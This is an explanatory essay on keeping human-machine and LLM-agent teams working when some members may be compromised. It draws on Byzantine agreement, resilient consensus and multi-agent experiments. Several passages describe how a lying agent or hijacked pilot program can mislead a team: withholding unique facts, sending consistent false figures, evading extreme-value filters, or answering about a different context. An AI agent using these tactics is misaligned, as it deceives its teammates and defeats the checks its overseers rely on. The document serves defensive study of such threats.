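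It would make sense to demand stronger evidence before replacing a person than before reinstalling a machine's software. Suppose that leaving a compromised member in place loses the team 25 missions' worth of work, and that acting loses only the time the member is out of service. Reinstalling a vehicle's software takes two missions, so it is worthwhile if the probability of compromise is above 2 ÷ 25, or 8%. Replacing an analyst takes five, so the probability has to be above 20%. In the first example, where loyal members fail 5% of tests, a member who fails one test has a 9% probability of being compromised, which is enough to reinstall the vehicle's software but not to replace the analyst. The command centre could have a second person check her work until she has taken another test.

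Secret tests may change how people behave even if they pass every one. In DASH, an analyst who disagrees with the classifier is trusted less, as is everyone else who handled the picture. If she knows this and can see the classifier's answer, she has a reason to agree with it even when she thinks it is wrong. The team would then lose disagreements that might have exposed a compromised classifier. She might also become less willing to admit mistakes, a reluctance already seen in the low-performing drone crews. None of these effects appeared in the simulation because the simulated analyst had no career to protect. Wan and colleagues say they plan to study how deception affects trust and how open a team should be about it.

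The bait can mislead loyal teammates. If a vehicle reports a planted truck, its neighbours may drive over to photograph it, and the truck may enter the shared model as a real object. The command centre has to remove it later and check that nobody has acted on it. On the drone crew, a fake target would use up the photographer's time as well as the pilot's.

Airports limit some of these problems by telling screeners that fake threats will appear, but not when. According to Becker and colleagues, the system reveals that a threat was fake as soon as a screener catches it, so the screener doesn't go on believing that there was a gun in the bag, and nobody has to search for it. A surveillance team could do the same, though neither study measured how the tests affect trust between colleagues. Immediate feedback would also show a compromised analyst what the bait looks like, so the command centre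 would have to keep changing it.

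## How can a team coordinate without knowing who is compromised?

A bait task may take many missions to expose a compromised member, and until then the team has to keep working without knowing who it is. Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980, originally for computer systems with faulty parts that send conflicting information to different parts of the system. Their results depend only on who can tell what to whom, so they also apply to people.

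### Three members and one liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that ensures all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and, if the commander is loyal, that they follow the order the commander sent.

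The drone crew faces the same problem when the navigator sends an altitude limit to the photographer and the pilot program. Suppose the photographer receives "2,000 feet", but the pilot program reports that it received "2,600 feet". Either the navigator sent 2,000 to both and the pilot program is misreporting it, or the navigator sent them different figures and the pilot program's report is accurate. The photographer sees the same messages in both cases, so she can't work out which teammate is compromised as long as that teammate's messages stay consistent.

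The photographer still has to choose an altitude. If the navigator is loyal, the right choice is the 2,000 feet she received directly. Since she can't tell the two cases apart, she has to choose 2,000 feet in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal pilot program has to follow the 2,600 feet it received. A lying navigator can therefore make two loyal teammates plan for different altitudes, even though neither has made a mistake.

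Lamport and colleagues prove that a team needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* liars, so it needs four members for one liar and seven for two. Settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower the number.

Suppose the crew adds a sensor operator. The navigator sends the limit to the other three, they tell each other what they received, and everyone uses the majority figure. If the pilot program sends a false figure of 2,600, the photographer still has 2,000 from both the navigator and the sensor operator, so she uses 2,000. If the navigator sends three different figures, the other three end up with the same set and can all fall back on a default they agreed beforehand. The crew may never learn who sent a false figure. In the first case, the photographer can't tell whether the pilot program changed the figure or the navigator sent it 2,600, but every loyal member uses 2,000 either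 way.

With this protection, one order takes 9 messages in a team of four and 156 in a team of seven that has to withstand two liars. Computers can exchange that many, but a crew two minutes from a target doesn't have time to. The procedure also assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that everyone notices when one is missing.

Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. The pilot program can't claim that the navigator sent 2,600 feet unless it can show her signature on that figure. If the photographer sees the navigator's signature on two different figures, she knows that the navigator is the liar. With signed messages, three members are enough to withstand one liar, and Lamport and colleagues' 1982 procedure works for any number of liars. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) had set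 a stricter requirement of 2*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* liars, even with signatures. The 1982 procedure guarantees only that loyal members follow the same order. If they settle a question by majority vote, they must also outnumber the liars, which takes 2*f* + 1 members.

Signatures don't stop a compromised navigator from signing a false limit and sending the same one to everybody. The crew would then agree on a wrong figure. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend several separate input devices for any important reading, such as extra radars in a missile defence system.

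### Throwing out the extremes

Teams often have to agree on a number, such as an arrival time or the height of a hill, and members can do this by repeatedly averaging their estimates. But a single member that never changes its own estimate can pull the others to any value it chooses. Resilient consensus methods prevent this by ignoring extreme reports. If four members report 10, 11, 12 and 100, the mean is 33.25, but dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves 11 and 12, with a mean of 11.5.

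*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) refines this older rule. Each member always keeps its own value and drops up to *F* values above it and up to *F* below, where *F* is the largest number of liars it expects. In the example, with *F* set to 1, the member who reported 10 drops only the 100 and moves to 11. The members who reported 11 and 12 each drop the 10 and the 100, and both move to 11.5. After one round, the loyal members are within 0.5 of each other, without knowing whether the fourth was lying.

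The rule guarantees that loyal members' values stay within the range in which they started, provided there are no more than *F* liars, but not that the members will agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of eight members in two groups of four, in which each member hears from everyone in its own group and from two members of the other. If one group starts at 10, the other at 20, and *F* is 2, every member discards both outside reports as extreme. Both groups then keep their starting values indefinitely, even though nobody is lying. To prevent this, enough members need enough direct links outside their own group, which takes attention as well as bandwidth when the members are people.

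### The specialist who is right

Discarding extremes works best when everybody is measuring the same thing. Suppose the four numbers are estimates of how many minutes a rescue team will need to reach a victim. Three members have looked at the map and say 10, 11 and 12. The fourth says 100 because she has just seen that the bridge is down. The rule gives 11.5 minutes and discards her estimate, the only one that accounts for the bridge, just as it would if she were lying.

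Human-machine teams are especially prone to this mistake because they divide up the work, so their members know different things. Research on "hidden profiles" shows that groups neglect knowledge that only some members have, even when no rule tells them to. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by pooling the facts they hold separately.

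*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four team members choose where to evacuate people. Everyone knows that West City has hotels ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one member knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. The other two members hold facts about a supply truck and a fire that together rule out the tunnel to East Town. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

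Li and colleagues tried three such tasks with groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right when given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both kinds of group, but neither did nearly as well as its members could with all the facts. In a larger test with 65 tasks and 15 language models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others might know. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Human groups have had the same problem for decades. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spent substantially more of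 their discussion on information every member had than on information only one member had.

A compromised member can exploit this by withholding what it knows. If the member who knows about the dam is hostile, it can just not mention the dam. The other members won't notice the omission, because they won't receive contradictory messages or an extreme number, and they didn't know there was anything to leave out.

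A sensible compromise is to discard the most extreme reports only when all the members are reading the same kind of instrument. When an unusual report comes from a member whose job gives her different information, her teammates should ask what she saw before they discard it. A loyal specialist can usually point to something they can check, such as a photograph. This takes time, and a liar can invent evidence, but a false report is easier to catch when the sender has to support it with more than a number.

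### When several members make the same mistake

Majority votes are useful because most members are unlikely to be wrong at once. Suppose three members each answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three are wrong with probability 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three are copies of one program that always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single member.

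Real teams are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all three members rely on a map that is wrong 5% of the time, and each also makes separate mistakes that raise their total error rate to 10%. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more members who use the same map could not bring that rate below 5%.

An attacker makes this worse. If a team runs four copies of a pilot program, the 3*f* + 1 needed to tolerate one liar, a flaw that lets somebody hijack one copy will probably let them hijack all four. The formula is only useful if there is some reason to think that the number of liars, *f*, will stay small. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on many AI agents acting together, which is a reason not to treat the agents in a large group as independent sources.

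A mixed team has a potential advantage here because a person and a program may well fail on different pictures or be vulnerable to different attacks. The team loses that advantage if the person sees the program's answer first and goes along with it. If an analyst records her own answer before looking at the classifier's, the two judgements stay more independent, but she has to spend time on pictures the classifier could have handled alone.

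### Teams of language models

Teams of language models are useful for testing these ideas because researchers can replace a member with a faulty one and repeat the same task hundreds of times. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared three ways of organising a team, using models that are now old. Faulty agents reduced accuracy by about 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams of equals, and 23.7% in chains where each agent passed its work to the next. Hierarchies probably did better because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer and can notice when one is wrong, whereas the next agent in a chain sees only one. This advantage presumably disappears if the agent at the top is the faulty one. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), the same research found that letting agents challenge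 each other's output and adding a reviewer recovered, at best, 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. This requires extra checks on every piece of work.

Agreement itself can be difficult for these teams. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 small language models to settle on any one of the numbers, between 0 and 50, that the members had started with. Even without a liar, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Adding liars to a group of eight honest agents made agreement rarer, but the honest agents mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad value.

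Warnings about liars also made agreement less likely. In runs with no liars, the larger of the two models reached valid agreement 75.4% of the time when its instructions didn't mention liars and 59.1% of the time when they said there might be some. A human crew might react differently, but telling people to suspect each other could plausibly slow them down.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether trimming extreme proposals helps agents agree. Fifteen honest copies of a small Llama model had to agree on a number while other copies tried to prevent it. The 3*f* + 1 rule allows up to seven liars in this setup, but the agents often failed to agree with far fewer. In one set of ten trials with two liars, they agreed once. When the researchers removed the extreme proposals before the agents saw them, the agents agreed in all ten trials. Trimming enough proposals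 to handle six liars also worked when there were four, two or none, so a team may need only a rough upper limit on the number of liars.

The test was easy for this method because the liars pushed towards the ends of the scale, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest range. The task also had no right answer, so the experiment measured similarity but not accuracy.

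A team could also give more weight to confident members, but a compromised member can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore has the receiver of an answer judge how much confidence it deserves, instead of using the sender's estimate. People should do the same, so the navigator should judge the pilot program's report by what she can check rather than by how confidently it is worded.

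### An answer to the wrong question

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent language models on decisions that have right answers. Each model leads a team and has to collect facts from its colleagues. In one task, it has to decide whether a candidate is eligible, which depends on a clearance in March. An unreliable colleague may report the candidate's failed clearance from April, give a figure too vague to settle the matter, or overlook the request. These colleagues aren't hostile, and they give the right information if the leader asks again in the right way. Each model tried 1,000 tasks in each condition.

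| Leader | All colleagues reliable | One answers about the wrong context | One gives an incomplete answer | One misses the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

Nearly all the models coped well when a colleague didn't reply, but most did badly when a colleague gave a plausible answer to a slightly different question. Claude Opus 5 followed up on such answers in 90.8% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%. The two were about equally good with reliable colleagues, so a team that tested them only under normal conditions would have missed this difference. Once told exactly what to ask, four of six models came close to their normal accuracy, so they could mostly repair the problem but often hadn't noticed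 it. When one colleague made each kind of mistake in the same task, the six models tested were right between 5.8% and 45.2% of the time.

A hostile colleague would probably do more damage, since it could choose the most misleading context and repeat the lie when the leader asked again. The drone crew's shorthand would make this easy because its one-line message doesn't name the waypoint, which everybody expects to be the next one. A compromised navigator could send real figures for a different waypoint, and the message would look normal. Adding the waypoint's name would let the pilot and the photographer check the figures against the mission file, but the message would lose some of the brevity that the shared model made possible.

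### What a human-machine team can adopt

*Separate sources of evidence* have the strongest argument behind them, but it comes from mathematics and computer engineering, not from experiments with human-machine teams. The second source has to be kept up to date, and the crew also has to stop and find out why whenever the two sources disagree.

*Need-to-know sharing* limits what a compromised member can reveal or exploit, and DASH gives members with lower trust scores less information for the same reason. But it may also lead to worse decisions, since groups in the hidden-profile studies decided badly when each member had only some of the facts. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents recovered much less well from disruptions when they couldn't communicate, especially in harder scenarios, and that human groups were more resilient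 throughout.

A team can reduce this problem by sharing observations more freely than plans. Even if the crew doesn't tell the pilot program which target matters most, the program should still be able to report a storm and receive its teammates' warnings. Members should also know who holds what kind of information, so they know whom to ask. Li and colleagues never told their agents that the others had different facts, and a simple communication structure improved the results substantially.

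Requiring several members to *confirm irreversible acts* protects a team from a member that has behaved well until then. Suppose a rescue team is about to demolish a wall. If any member can give the order, a single liar can cause a disaster. If two members must both approve, a liar can't cause a disaster but can block the work forever. If two out of three must approve, one liar can't do either, as long as the two loyal members agree. In general, a team of 2*f* + 1 members that requires *f* + 1 approvals can withstand *f* liars in this way. Three members are enough here because a single device counts the approvals, so the members don't have to agree among themselves about who said what. That device has to be trustworthy, and each member has to check the wall independently instead of copying a teammate's approval.

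This argument relies on counting, and an experiment would be needed to show whether busy people check before they approve. The time needed for confirmation is easier to estimate. If each confirmation takes 20 seconds, confirming 100 decisions would take more than half an hour, but confirming only the two irreversible ones would take 40 seconds.

*Fallback roles* let work continue when the team stops relying on a member. In *MA-Mesh* (2026), a design for teams of language models, a coordinating model specifies in advance when an agent should be replaced and how another agent takes over its role. In a team of people and machines, the replacement may be a person who has to stay in practice at a job she rarely does. An attacker may try to trigger a replacement to remove a loyal member or bring in a weaker one.

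A default action is a simpler fallback. In Lamport and colleagues' solution, lieutenants retreat if no order arrives. The drone crew could likewise agree that if it can't settle on an altitude, the aircraft will climb to a safe height and skip the target. Everyone can predict this without exchanging a message, but an attacker who wants the crew to miss the photograph only has to cause enough confusion to trigger the default.

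Training with planned disruptions prepares a team to coordinate when its routine stops working. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training Adaptive Teams*, call this perturbation training. Trainers interrupt the team's usual pattern in a simulator so that members have to find other ways to exchange what they need. The aim is for them to use that experience in new situations. *Better Teamwork Comes From Facing Challenges*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes several studies in which this training seemed to improve coordination by making people more flexible, and contrasts it with the "shared knowledge" approach to building teams. Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) applied the idea to human-robot teams and reported that people and a robot worked together effectively after training in simulation.

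*Team coordination dynamics* (2010) suggests that familiarity can be a disadvantage. It found that teams with mixed membership, which had not worked together for long, adapted better to unexpected problems. A team could therefore rotate its members occasionally, but they would lose some of what they had learned about each other, including the shorthand that saves them time.

None of this shows that disruption training helps against a teammate that lies. Most of the drone crews missed the hijacking despite plenty of earlier practice with ordinary failures. Trainers could include a few missions in which the pilot denies what it is doing, without telling the crew which ones. They would need to count how often crews wrongly report an uncompromised pilot as well as how often they catch a hijacked one, because a crew that had learned to report every odd turn would catch every hijacking but be very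 hard to work with.
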